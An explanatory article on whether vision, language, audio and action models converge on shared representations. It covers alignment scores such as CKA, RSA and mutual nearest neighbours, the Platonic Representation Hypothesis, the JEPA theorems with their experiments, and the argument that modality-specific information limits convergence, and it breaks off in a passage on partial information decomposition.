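# Modality-specific information as a limit on convergence between vision, language, audio and action models

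## How the representations of different modalities are compared

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to represent the same things in similar ways. Early work compared networks that all took images as input. Later work took on the harder case of comparing networks with different kinds of input, such as images and text. Researchers dispute how far such networks can converge, because a picture and a sentence each carry information that the other lacks.

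For example, a network trained only on images receives a photograph of a dog asleep on a porch, and a network trained only on text receives the caption "a dog asleep on a porch". Each network computes a long list of numbers from its input. Could two such networks, if they were good enough, end up representing the scene alike?

A modality is a kind of data through which a model observes the world, such as images, text, sound, touch or a robot's actions. In the example, the dog is shared information because either the photograph or the caption is enough to recover it. The grain of the boards and the angle of the light are modality-specific information because the caption omits them. A caption could also add something the photograph does not show, such as that the dog belongs to a neighbour. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of touch,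 which could convey the shapes of the objects in a picture but not their colours.

### Representations and similarity structure

A representation is the vector of numbers that a network computes for an input. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that each number is the activation of one artificial neuron, and that researchers usually look at one layer of the network at a time. Modern layers have thousands of neurons, so each vector has thousands of numbers. Vectors from the same model are easy to compare, and inputs with related content tend to get vectors that point in similar directions.

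Comparing vectors from different models directly makes no sense. The 17th number in the image model's vector has nothing to do with the 17th number in the text model's, and the two vectors may not even have the same number of dimensions. The problem arises even between two runs of the same training procedure. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that the vector for "cat" will point in different directions after the two runs, because each run starts from random values. Yet a simple transformation maps all the vectors from one run onto those from the other. The information lies in how "cat" relates to every other word, and those relations stay the same when the direction changes.

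Researchers therefore choose a set of items, measure how similar each pair of items is inside each model, and compare the results. The table of pairwise similarities for one model is called its similarity structure for those items. Neuroscientists were already using this method. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) explains that it is hard to establish which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another, or to which unit of a computer model. Tables of dissimilarities between stimuli can be compared without matching neurons or units, and they also show which distinctions a brain region preserves and which it discards.

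Two image models can process the same photographs, so their tables have the same rows and columns. An image model and a text model have no input in common, and paired data have to supply the link. These are items that exist in both modalities, such as photographs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with captions $y_1, \dots, y_n$. If $f$ is the image model and $g$ the text model, Huh and colleagues define their similarity structures, which they call kernels, by inner products:

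$$S_{ij} = f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j), \qquad T_{ij} = g(y_i) \cdot g(y_j).$$

Row $i$ now stands for the same item in both tables. Their main comparison of image and text models used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The pairing is partly a convention because, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Back into Plato's Cave*, one photograph has many valid captions and one caption fits many photographs. A list that gives each photograph exactly one caption is therefore simpler than most real data.

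### Three alignment scores

An alignment score condenses two similarity structures into one number. Researchers in this field mostly use three such scores, which can differ a good deal on the same data.

To compute the mutual nearest-neighbour score, a researcher lists the $k$ items most similar to item $i$ in one model, lists the $k$ most similar in the other, and counts the overlap. With $L_i$ for the first list and $M_i$ for the second, the score is the average share in common:

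$$m_{\text{NN}} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |L_i \cap M_i|.$$

The score runs from 0 (no item has any neighbours in common between the two models) to 1 (every item has the same neighbours in both). The gallery is the set of items searched for neighbours.

We can calculate the score by hand for five captioned photographs with $k = 2$. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose each model has a single neuron. Each representation is then one number, and the distance between two items is the difference between their numbers. The image model places scenes with the same background close together, while the text model places the two captions about dogs close together.

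| Item | Image model | Text model | Two nearest (image) | Two nearest (text) | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog asleep on a porch | 0 | 0 | B, C | C, B | 2/2 |
| B: cat asleep on a porch | 1 | 4 | A, C | C, A | 2/2 |
| C: dog running on a beach | 4 | 1 | D, B | A, B | 1/2 |
| D: surfer on a beach | 6 | 9 | C, B | E, B | 1/2 |
| E: truck on a motorway | 13 | 11 | D, C | D, B | 1/2 |

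In the image model, the nearest neighbours of item C are the surfer at distance 2 and the cat at distance 3. In the text model, they are the other dog at distance 1 and the cat at distance 3. Only the cat is on both lists, so C contributes one half. The average over the five items is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½)/5 = 0.7.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this chance level is $k/(n-1)$. With $k = 1$ the score drops to 0.2, just under the chance level of 0.25, because only the truck keeps its nearest neighbour. With $k = 4$ the score is 1 for any two models, since each list then contains all the other items. A mutual nearest-neighbour score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $k$ and the gallery size.

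The score depends only on which items are nearest to which. It doesn't change if all the vectors of one model are rotated, every distance is doubled, remote items are moved further away, or the neighbours within a list are reordered. When $k$ is small and the gallery is crowded, a high score requires the models to agree on fine structure. Koepke and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a car. The image model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the text model's is a caption about the same model of car in any pose. The overlap is zero, even though both choices are sensible.

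Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole table of similarities instead of short lists. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Put one model's vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the other's in the rows of $Y$, and subtract from each column its mean. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

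where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of products, entry by entry, of the two tables of inner products, so the score is high when pairs with a large inner product in one model also have a large one in the other. The denominator removes overall scale. Rotation has no effect on CKA, but stretching a single direction does.

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote the formula in a way that shows what dominates it:

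$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

Each $u$ is a pattern of variation across the items, and each $\lambda$ is the amount of variation that follows the pattern. CKA weights the match between two patterns by the product of their amounts. If the largest difference among the items is between animals and vehicles, agreement on that difference can determine most of the score, while agreement on differences between dog breeds hardly affects it. CKA therefore mainly measures coarse structure. In the five-item example, CKA is 85²/(106.8 × 94), or 0.72, and the truck, which is far from the center in both models, contributes 49.2 of the 85.

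Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the neuroscientists' version. In the account that Kriegeskorte and Kievit give, the researcher records the response to each item, computes the dissimilarity of every pair of responses, and correlates the two systems' dissimilarities. The usual choice for comparing models is Spearman's rank correlation $\rho_S$:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho_S(d_X, d_Y),$$

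where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ each list the $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise distances. Five items give ten distances. The running dog and the surfer are the second-closest pair in the image model and only the seventh-closest in the text model; over all ten pairs the correlation is 0.50. Since only ranks enter, uniform scaling has no effect. Nor does rotation, provided the distance is Euclidean or cosine; Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note that this depends on the distance chosen.

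RSA compares the full ordering of distances, which reflects both coarse and fine structure. It gives a pair of near neighbours the same weight as a pair of items with nothing in common, and a varied collection has far more unrelated pairs than near neighbours. To isolate fine structure, Koepke and colleagues also compute RSA separately within each category, for instance among pictures of one kind of animal.

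Researchers disagree about which score to use. Huh and colleagues preferred mutual nearest neighbours because they found CKA too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. CKA is strict about numerical similarities across all pairs, but coarse in the weight it gives to the largest differences. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that comparing the neighbour score with CKA or RSA changes two things at once: the scale, local or global, and whether the score registers only which items are related or also how far apart they are. They add a global score that registers only which items are related. To compute it, they join all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and count the links the two networks share. In the five-item example, the networks share two links out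 of four.

All of these scores need a baseline. Gröger and colleagues show that CKA between two unrelated representations is above zero and grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of items. Huh and colleagues scored every pair of layers and kept the highest score, which inflates the result further because the maximum over more pairs is higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues propose shuffling the captions among the photographs, recomputing the score many times, including the search over layers, and counting only the amount by which the true pairing's score exceeds the shuffled scores.

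### Grades of sameness

Two representations are identical if they assign every item the same numbers in the same order. Researchers do not expect this of separately trained networks, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary.

Equality up to a rotation is the strongest form of sameness that anyone seriously claims. The allowed changes also include reflections and reorderings of the neurons, and Klabunde and colleagues explain that all of them preserve every distance and angle between items. If uniform rescaling is also allowed, this is roughly what "the same representation" means in the claim of full convergence. A linear CKA of exactly 1 guarantees that two representations are the same in this sense for the items tested, apart from a shift of the whole set. An RSA score of 1 guarantees only that the distances come in the same order, and a mutual nearest-neighbour score of 1 guarantees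 only that the neighbour lists match.

A weaker relation holds when an invertible linear map carries one representation onto the other. Such a map can stretch some directions more than others, which can change which items are neighbours. For example, (1, 0) is closer to the origin than (0, 2) is, but tripling the horizontal axis moves it to (3, 0), which is farther away. One argument for ignoring such changes is that the next layer of a network can undo any invertible linear map. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity score unchanged by all such maps cannot tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are items and the items' vectors are linearly independent. A perfect linear fit then exists regardless of what the models have learned, so a fitted map is informative only if it also works on items that were not used to fit it.

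They also trained ten image networks of identical design from different random starts and tried to match each layer of one network to its counterpart in another. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time. Canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by invertible linear maps, did so 1.4% or 10.6% of the time, depending on how its results were averaged. This gap was specific to that design, and all the measures did reasonably well on Transformer networks.

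Models may also give the same outputs using different representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this for a network with two linear layers, which turns an input $x$ into a hidden representation $W_1x$ and then an output $W_2W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible $Q$, changes the hidden vectors but leaves every output the same. On a task of placing items in a hierarchy, they found a perfect solution whose hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant. In solutions with the smallest possible weights, however, the data determine the hidden vectors up to a rotation or reflection. Equal performance is therefore weak evidence of equal representation unless something else, such as a pressure towards small weights, limits the possible solutions.

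### The positions in dispute

Huh and colleagues hypothesise that as models grow and train on more data and tasks, their representations approach one shared statistical model of reality, whatever the modality. The opposing view is that modality-specific information rules this out, because a model cannot represent information that is missing from its data. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, made this point to Quanta Magazine by observing that people still visit art museums when they could read the catalogue. Koepke and colleagues hold a third view, that models of different modalities converge on broad categories but arrange the detail within them differently.

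## The case for full convergence

Huh and colleagues start from the premise that all data comes from the same world. A camera turns a scene into pixels, and a person describing the scene turns it into words, so the regularities in large collections of photographs and sentences have the same cause. A model that captures either set of regularities well enough ends up modelling the world behind them, and two good models of the same world should resemble each other.

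*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses "shared statistical model of reality" to mean a representation of the joint distribution of the events that produce the data, including which events happen, how often, and together with which others. It calls this the platonic representation, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. Phillip Isola, one of the paper's four authors, extends the comparison to other modalities in the MIT EECS article *Understanding the nuances of human-like intelligence*, where he describes language, images and sound as "different shadows on the wall" from which one can infer an underlying causal reality.

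In 2021, Bansal and colleagues described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all well-performing networks represent the world alike. Huh and colleagues later made the stronger claim that this common representation reflects the statistics of reality. Good models could resemble one another without this being true, since they might all distort reality in the same convenient way.

### Three pressures towards one representation

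Huh and colleagues propose that three things push models together: more tasks, more capacity and a bias towards simplicity.

Every task rules out some representations. A representation that separates dogs from cats may be useless for judging distances, so fewer representations can serve both tasks than either one alone. Training on web-scale data amounts to training on many tasks, because predicting the next word of a recipe takes different knowledge from predicting the next word of a court report. Huh and colleagues tested this on 78 image models. They counted how many of 19 classification tasks each model solved, defined as reaching 80% of the best model's performance, and measured how closely the models' representations aligned on 1,000 photographs of places. Representations were more similar among models that solved many tasks than among models that solved few.

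The contravariance principle holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove theorems based on a version of it. The theorems concern two networks that solve the same hard task with no more neurons than they need. If a linear map relates the networks' final layers, then linear maps also relate all the earlier layers, and the individual neurons match apart from a rescaling. The theorems assume that both networks receive the same inputs, so they apply to two image models but not to an image model and a text model.

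The argument from capacity is that larger networks can represent more functions. If one representation is best for a training objective, two small networks may both be unable to represent it and settle on different approximations, whereas two large networks can both reach it. When the objectives differ, the argument works only if those objectives have nearly the same optimum, which is disputed for images and text.

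A model large enough to represent the best solution can also represent many needlessly complicated ones. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple fits to the data, partly because of explicit penalties on large weights and partly as a by-product of training, and that this bias grows with model size. Braun and colleagues show how much such a bias can matter: in their linear networks, the hidden vectors were arbitrary until a preference for small weights determined them.

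*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves that a bias of this general sort can give networks made of linear layers perfectly matching representations, even when their inputs differ. Most of the lowest-error solutions do not match, for the same reason as in the networks of Braun and colleagues. But stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches, in effect also penalises large gradients. Among the lowest-error solutions, those with the smallest gradients all have the same representation up to rotation and scale, in every layer, however deep the network is.

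The proof assumes that an invertible matrix converts one network's inputs into the other's, so both receive the same information. It also assumes that both networks learn to predict the same target outputs. No matrix converts a caption into its photograph, and image and language models don't normally share targets. The result shows that training can select one of infinitely many equally accurate representations, but its assumptions exclude modality-specific information.

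### The pointwise-mutual-information argument

These pressures do not determine what the models would converge on. Huh and colleagues therefore describe an idealised world and work out what one kind of learner would represent in it. They present the result as one candidate for the platonic representation, and other assumptions might lead to a different one.

In the case for full convergence, the world is a sequence of discrete events $z_1, \dots, z_T$. Each modality is a deterministic, one-to-one function of these events, so every event has its own distinct image $x$ and text $y$, and no information is lost.

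The learner is contrastive. It receives two observations and has to classify them as a positive pair, from nearby moments, or a negative pair, drawn independently. Let $P_{\text{co}}(x_a, x_b)$ be the probability that a positive pair consists of $x_a$ and $x_b$, let $P(x_a)$ be the overall frequency of $x_a$, and let positive pairs make up a share $q$ of the training data. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a given pair is positive are

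$$\log\frac{q\,P_{\text{co}}(x_a,x_b)}{(1-q)\,P(x_a)P(x_b)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P_{\text{co}}(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)}}_{K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a,x_b)} + \text{constant}.$$

The term $K_{\text{PMI}}$ is the pointwise mutual information of the two observations, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose dogs, leads and surfboards each make up 10% of observations. If a dog and a lead form 3% of positive pairs, against the 1% expected by chance, their pointwise mutual information is log 3, or about 1.1. If a dog and a surfboard form 0.1% of positive pairs, theirs is log 0.1, or about −2.3.

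The learner scores a pair by the inner product of its two vectors, and the best possible score is the log odds. At the optimum, therefore,

$$f_X(x_a)\cdot f_X(x_b) = K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a,x_b) + c_X,$$

where $c_X$ is a constant. Dogs and leads get vectors that point in similar directions because they turn up together.

So far this concerns images alone. The step to other modalities comes from the one-to-one observations. If every event has exactly one image and one text, then two images occur together exactly as often as the two events behind them, and so do the two texts. The pointwise mutual information is the same number in all three cases:

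$$f_X(x_a)\cdot f_X(x_b) - c_X = K_{\text{PMI}}(z_a,z_b) = f_Y(y_a)\cdot f_Y(y_b) - c_Y.$$

The image learner and the text learner therefore have the same similarity structure, up to a constant. Subtracting each model's mean vector removes the constants and leaves two sets of vectors that differ only by a rotation or reflection. This is full convergence, and the same reasoning applies to sound, force or any other one-to-one observation.

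The argument has a technical gap because inner products cannot reproduce every table of numbers. Huh and colleagues prove that inner products can reproduce the table if different events co-occur no more often than chance, all at nearly the same rate, and each event co-occurs often enough with itself. The dog and the lead break this condition because they co-occur more often than chance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Huh and colleagues call it "somewhat strict" and expect that others can relax it.

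The assumption that observations correspond one-to-one with events matters far more. If one caption fits two different events, its co-occurrence rates blend those of both events, and the text model has one vector where the image model has two. Huh and colleagues accept that real captions can be ambiguous in this way, and they note in their summary of the hypothesis that the text "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green.

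The argument makes two further assumptions that get less attention. The first is that both modalities record the same events with the same frequencies. People photograph weddings far more often than tax returns but write about both, so the statistics of real photographs and text would differ even if each photograph had a perfect caption. The second is that the models are contrastive learners. Some image and sentence encoders are, but large language models are not, because they learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word).

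### The evidence of 2024

The empirical case rested on large language models. Huh and colleagues compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with image models trained to classify photographs, fill in masked patches, match different crops of a photograph (DINOv2), or match photographs to captions (CLIP). They computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k = 10$ on their 1,024 Wikipedia images, where chance would give about 0.01.

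A language model's alignment with the image models rose roughly linearly with its ability to predict web text. Larger and better image models were also more closely aligned with language models. CLIP had the highest alignment, as expected of a model trained on captions, but its alignment fell after further training on image classification alone. Language models more closely aligned with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

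The top score was 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicated strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain. Their first attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend. In 2024 the argument for convergence rested more on the rise in scores with scale than on their level. Gröger and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues have since disputed how far that rise extends.

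"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also tests the pointwise-mutual-information account directly, using colour. For images, it samples 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from small photographs and computes how much more often each pair of colours occurs together than expected by chance. For language, it places 20 colour words in sentences such as "This color is red" and takes the vectors from two text models, one trained contrastively and one trained to fill in missing words. It then arranges the colours in three dimensions so that distances match the dissimilarities from each source.

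All the arrangements roughly matched one another and a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. So the statistics of neighbouring pixels and the statistics of text produce about the same geometry, as the argument predicts. Colour is a favourable case, however, because each of the twenty basic colours has its own name, which makes the observations close to one-to-one. The image side was also a table of counts rather than a trained network.

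### Balestriero and LeCun's theorem

In October 2026 Randall Balestriero of Brown University and Yann LeCun of New York University offered a proof for a different class of models, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A JEPA learns from pairs of inputs that its designers declare to be views of each other, such as two crops of one photograph. Training pulls the vectors of the two views together, while a second term in the objective stops the network from giving every input the same vector.

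Their world is a finite set of states $z$, each with a probability $p(z)$. Modality $m$ shows state $z$ as $g_m(z)$, and $g_m$ is again one-to-one. Each training pair shows two states, $z$ and $z'$, and the distribution $\pi(z, z')$ gives the frequency of every such pair. Suppose that all modalities have the same $\pi$, so that the image pairs and the text pairs relate the same states equally often. Suppose also that the best solution is unique up to rotation. Then the best encoder $f_m$ for each modality satisfies

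$$f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m\,h(z),$$

where $h$ is a single embedding of the world's states and $Q_m$ is a rotation or reflection. Encoders trained separately on images, text and audio would then all be rotated copies of $h$.

The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Since the photograph determines the state, any function of photographs is also a function of states, written in different coordinates. The same holds for text. The image and text encoders therefore have the same optimisation problem and the same solutions.

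One of them, uniqueness up to rotation, needs a closer look. Balestriero and LeCun prove it for encoders whose dimensions have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. The best such encoder uses the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

$$K_{zz'} = \frac{\pi(z,z')}{\sqrt{p(z)\,p(z')}},$$

leaving out the trivial one that treats all states alike. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the states, and its eigenvalue $\mu$ measures how well the training pairs preserve the pattern.

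Imagine a world with four equally likely scenes, two with dogs and two with surfers. In training, each scene is paired with itself half the time, with the other scene of its kind 40% of the time, and with each of the remaining scenes 5% of the time. The contrast between dogs and surfers then has eigenvalue 0.8, and the contrast between the two scenes of each kind has eigenvalue 0.1.

An encoder with one dimension will give the dogs +1 and the surfers −1, or the reverse, so an image encoder and a text encoder can differ only in sign. If the encoders have two dimensions, the second could equally well separate the dog scenes from each other or the surfing scenes from each other. If the image encoder does one and the text encoder does the other, no rotation will reconcile them. The theorem excludes such ties by requiring a gap between the last eigenvalue the encoder uses and the next one. Even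 in this ideal world, the encoders reliably agree on the coarse distinction but can easily disagree on finer ones.

### When the training pairs differ

Real image models and text models do not learn from the same pairs of states. Balestriero and LeCun's second theorem limits the damage. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the matrices for two modalities, $k$ the number of dimensions, and $\delta$ the gap after the $k$th eigenvalue of $K_2$. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two embeddings is at most

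$$\frac{2\sqrt{2k}}{\delta}\,\|K_1-K_2\|_2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

In the example with dogs and surfers, a one-dimensional encoder has a gap of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the second modality's pairs change the matrix by 0.05, the embeddings differ by at most 0.2, on vectors of typical length 1. With a gap of 0.05, the same change gives a bound of 2.8, which is useless because even unrelated embeddings differ by at most 1.4. The bound is loose, since the actual distance never exceeded 18% of it on 300 randomly generated worlds. It still implies that distinctions with large gaps around them persist despite differences in training, while those near the end of the list may not.

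### The cost of a modality's own detail

In the model so far, each state has only one photograph and one caption. Balestriero and LeCun make it more realistic by letting each observation also carry a "nuisance", their term for modality-specific information that is independent of the state, such as the viewpoint of a photograph or the wording of a caption. They note that it is a nuisance only for alignment, since a system that acts through a camera has to keep track of the camera's viewpoint.

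For an encoder $f$ with $k$ dimensions, let $\rho(f)$ be the fraction of the embedding that the state explains, from 0 to 1. The third theorem states that, after the best rotation $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Q f_1(x_1) - f_2(x_2)\|^2 \;\geq\; 2k\,\bigl(1 - \min_m \rho(f_m)\bigr).$$

If an encoder uses 10 of its 100 dimensions only for viewpoint, then $\rho$ is 0.9 and the squared distance is at least 20, compared with 200 for unrelated encoders. Dimensions that hold modality-specific information cannot contribute to alignment, however good the other encoder is.

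Which details an encoder keeps depends on its training pairs. Two crops of one photograph share a viewpoint and lighting, so an encoder can match them partly by representing those details, whereas two captions written by different people for one photograph share little except the scene. Balestriero and LeCun call pairs of separate observations of the same state "good views" and pairs of corrupted copies of one observation "bad views". They prove that encoders trained on good views represent only the state, and that these encoders agree up to a rotation even though each state has many possible observations. With bad views, an encoder uses some dimensions for nuisance details, such as lighting, whenever the corruptions preserve any of those details better than they preserve the last of the $k$ patterns in the world.

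A fourth theorem covers any mixture of views. Each set of training pairs links states to one another, and two encoders agree about as closely as their patterns of links do, apart from an error that grows when pairs mix state with nuisance. Good views fix these links by design, while the links from bad views depend on the data. For example, masked captions can link different photographs of dogs if the same words remain, or unrelated products that share a brand name.

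Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction resembles training on bad views, because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, which shares its author and style. They also prove that the next-token objective determines a model's vectors at best up to an invertible linear map, a weaker guarantee than determining them up to a rotation. That could explain why language models align with vision only partly and mainly through scale. But the theorem about bad views does not strictly cover next-token prediction, and they treat this as a prediction to test.

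These results make the hypothesis more precise and narrower. Encoders agree fully when they leave out information specific to their own modality, and by the paper's definition DINOv2, which learns from image crops, does not leave it out. The proofs still assume that every observation determines its state. The paper acknowledges that "a caption sees only part of a photograph", but its theory accounts for this only indirectly, as a difference between the training pairs of the two modalities.

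### Tests of the theory

The cleanest tests keep the training texts fixed and vary only how they are paired. Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders with 33 million parameters on the captions of 29,000 photographs, five captions for each. On 1,000 new photographs, the version that learned from different captions of the same photograph had a mutual nearest-neighbour score of 0.232 with DINOv2, compared with 0.132 for one that learned from masked fragments of a single caption and 0.122 for one trained by next-token prediction. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph at a time raised its score only to 0.132, so knowing which captions belong together does not fully explain the first version's higher score.

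Each photograph had five captions, which made it possible to estimate how much of each embedding the scene explained. In the leading 32 dimensions, the fractions were 0.80 for good views, 0.66 for bad views and 0.61 for next-token prediction. Under the third theorem, the squared distances from DINOv2 must therefore be at least 12.6, 22.1 and 25.1, respectively. The measured squared distances were 33.5, 39.4 and 40.3, compared with 64 for unrelated encoders. They follow the predicted order, but wording accounts for well under half of the remaining distance between DINOv2 and the best text encoder.

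Agreement was also concentrated in a few directions. Between the good-view text encoder and the paper's own image encoder, the correlation was 0.70 along the leading direction of the text embedding and had fallen to about 0.1 by the sixtieth. The second theorem suggests this pattern, although noise in the weaker directions would also produce it.

Video made it possible to vary the image views too, since different frames of a clip are separate observations of one scene. Scores were 0.067 with good views for both text and images, 0.059 with good views for text only, 0.043 with good views for images only and 0.039 with good views for neither. DINOv2 agreed more with the image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on frames (0.132), so similar training pairs helped even when both sets were bad views.

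A larger experiment used text encoders with 109 million parameters, trained on texts that accompany 940 million web images. The encoders were scored against DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia benchmark and, in some cases, on 5,000 captioned photographs from the COCO collection.

| Text model | Wikipedia benchmark | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Good views, 109M parameters | 0.184 | 0.161 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts and size | 0.111 | – |
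| Bad views, same texts and size | 0.088 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 | 0.113 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 | 0.132 |

The small encoder beat a language model about 660 times its size. Good-view training also needed less data. A good-view encoder scored 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while a next-token model of the same size needed 900 million, or 42 times as many, to score 0.111. Each good-view sample contains three texts, so the saving in tokens was 14-fold. Huh and colleagues had expected training methods to differ in how efficiently they turn scale into convergence, and here they differed greatly. Among the Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, growing from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the score only from 0.118 to 0.128.

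The comparison with large language models has weaknesses that the comparison between views does not. The encoder learned from each web image's original text and two descriptions by an automatic captioner. The captioner's image encoder was CLIP, so the descriptions already contained information from image-text training. In a smaller experiment, replacing these descriptions with a paraphrase of the original text lowered the good-view score from 0.107 to 0.060, compared with 0.055 for bad views of the original text alone. The benchmark score was also sensitive to a training setting. The score of 0.184 is the mean of three runs. A fourth run, with twice the weight on the term that keeps vectors apart, scored 0.121, and the lower weight was chosen for later runs after that result was seen. The mean of all four runs is 0.168, still above the score for Qwen2.5-72B.

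The score of 0.184 is also not close to full convergence, since a small image encoder trained separately on the ImageNet photographs scored 0.407 with DINOv2. No experiment exactly met the conditions of the first theorem, because the image encoders mostly learned from crops.

There is better evidence that a rotation is the right kind of map for what the encoders do share. Balestriero and LeCun trained a caption writer on text alone to turn text vectors back into sentences. They then used 30,000 captioned photographs to fit a map from image vectors to text vectors. With a rotation as the map, captions for COCO photographs, which were not used in the fitting, scored 0.802 on a measure of overlap with human captions. An unrestricted linear map did slightly better on photographs from the collection used for fitting, 0.531 against 0.504, but scored only 0.635 on COCO because it had adapted to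 the fitting collection.

### Matching without any pairs

If two models share a geometry, we should be able to match them without any captioned photographs, just as we could match two unlabelled maps of the same coastline by shape. Huh and colleagues suggested that convergence might allow this. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) did it for existing image and language models in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*. They sorted the image vectors and the text vectors into 30 clusters each, and looked for the pairing of clusters that gave the highest CKA. After repeating this on many random samples, they used the result as a starting point and alternated between matching individual items and refitting a rotation.

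Across 21 combinations of models, an average of 15% of the candidates lay closer to an item than its true match did, compared with 50% by chance. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, the figure is 0.06%. The blind match sorted photographs into ten categories with 47% accuracy. CKA between the two models was a good predictor of how well the method would work. Schnaus and colleagues conclude that separately trained models share enough geometry for a coarse match, but not for matching individual items.

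Balestriero and LeCun ran the same method with their good-view encoder, again matching it to DINOv2. On a small collection, the encoder ranked the right caption first for 16% of photographs, with large differences between runs. The language models, CLIP's text encoder and the bad-view encoder each managed 0.3% at most. On the larger COCO collection, the bad-view encoder did nearly as well as the good-view one, and next-token prediction failed in half of its runs. The good-view encoder reduced the share of candidates closer to a typical photograph than the photograph's own captions, but that share was still 1.8%, or about 730 of 40,504.

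## The case that modality-specific information rules out full convergence

The convergence proofs assume that observations are one-to-one, meaning that a photograph or a caption determines the whole state of the world. Real observations rarely do this, since two balls of different colours can feel identical and one caption can fit many photographs. The main objection to full convergence is that no amount of training can recover information missing from the observations.

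Huh and colleagues raise this objection to their own hypothesis. They ask whether language can really describe watching a total solar eclipse, and how an image could convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", a counterexample they credit to an anonymous reviewer.

The eclipse is a weak example because it confuses the light that reaches an observer with the experience of being there. An image model receives only the light, which words can describe in as much detail as desired. The sentence about free speech is more useful because it shows that text can also contain information that a picture lacks. Touch and colour are the clearest case, since someone who feels a painted cube, however carefully, won't learn its colour.

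### The argument in five steps

Suppose the world contains eight equally likely objects, a cube and a sphere in each of four colours (red, orange, blue and green). A camera distinguishes all eight, so its reading carries 3 bits of information, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to single out one object. A touch sensor registers only the shape, which is 1 bit.

1. A red cube and a blue cube produce the same reading in the touch sensor and different readings in the camera.
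2. A touch model computes its vector from the sensor's reading, so it gives both cubes the same vector.
3. A capable image model gives the two cubes different vectors.
4. A rotation turns equal vectors into equal vectors and different vectors into different vectors.
5. Therefore no rotation turns the touch model's representation into the image model's.

In symbols, if $g(z) = g(z')$ for two states $z$ and $z'$, then $f(g(z)) = f(g(z'))$ for every function $f$. A larger network, more data or a better training objective changes $f$, so none of these can make the two outputs differ. Accepting a looser kind of sameness, such as equality up to an invertible linear map, doesn't help either, because step 4 holds for every one-to-one map.

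The two representations therefore cannot be identical, but the image model's could still contain the touch model's. If the image model uses one direction for shape and others for colour, dropping the colour directions leaves exactly what the touch model has. When each modality has information of its own, as the photograph and the caption of the dog on the porch do, neither representation can contain the other.

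For these eight objects, only step 3 is open to dispute. An image model could give all four cubes the same vector, and would then match the touch model perfectly. So full convergence is possible, but only if the image model discards the information that touch cannot detect.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Whether an image model can afford to ignore colour depends on what someone wants to predict from it. Partial information decomposition is a way of making this precise. It takes two modalities $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, and divides the information that the modalities provide about the target into four parts. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, write it as

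$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

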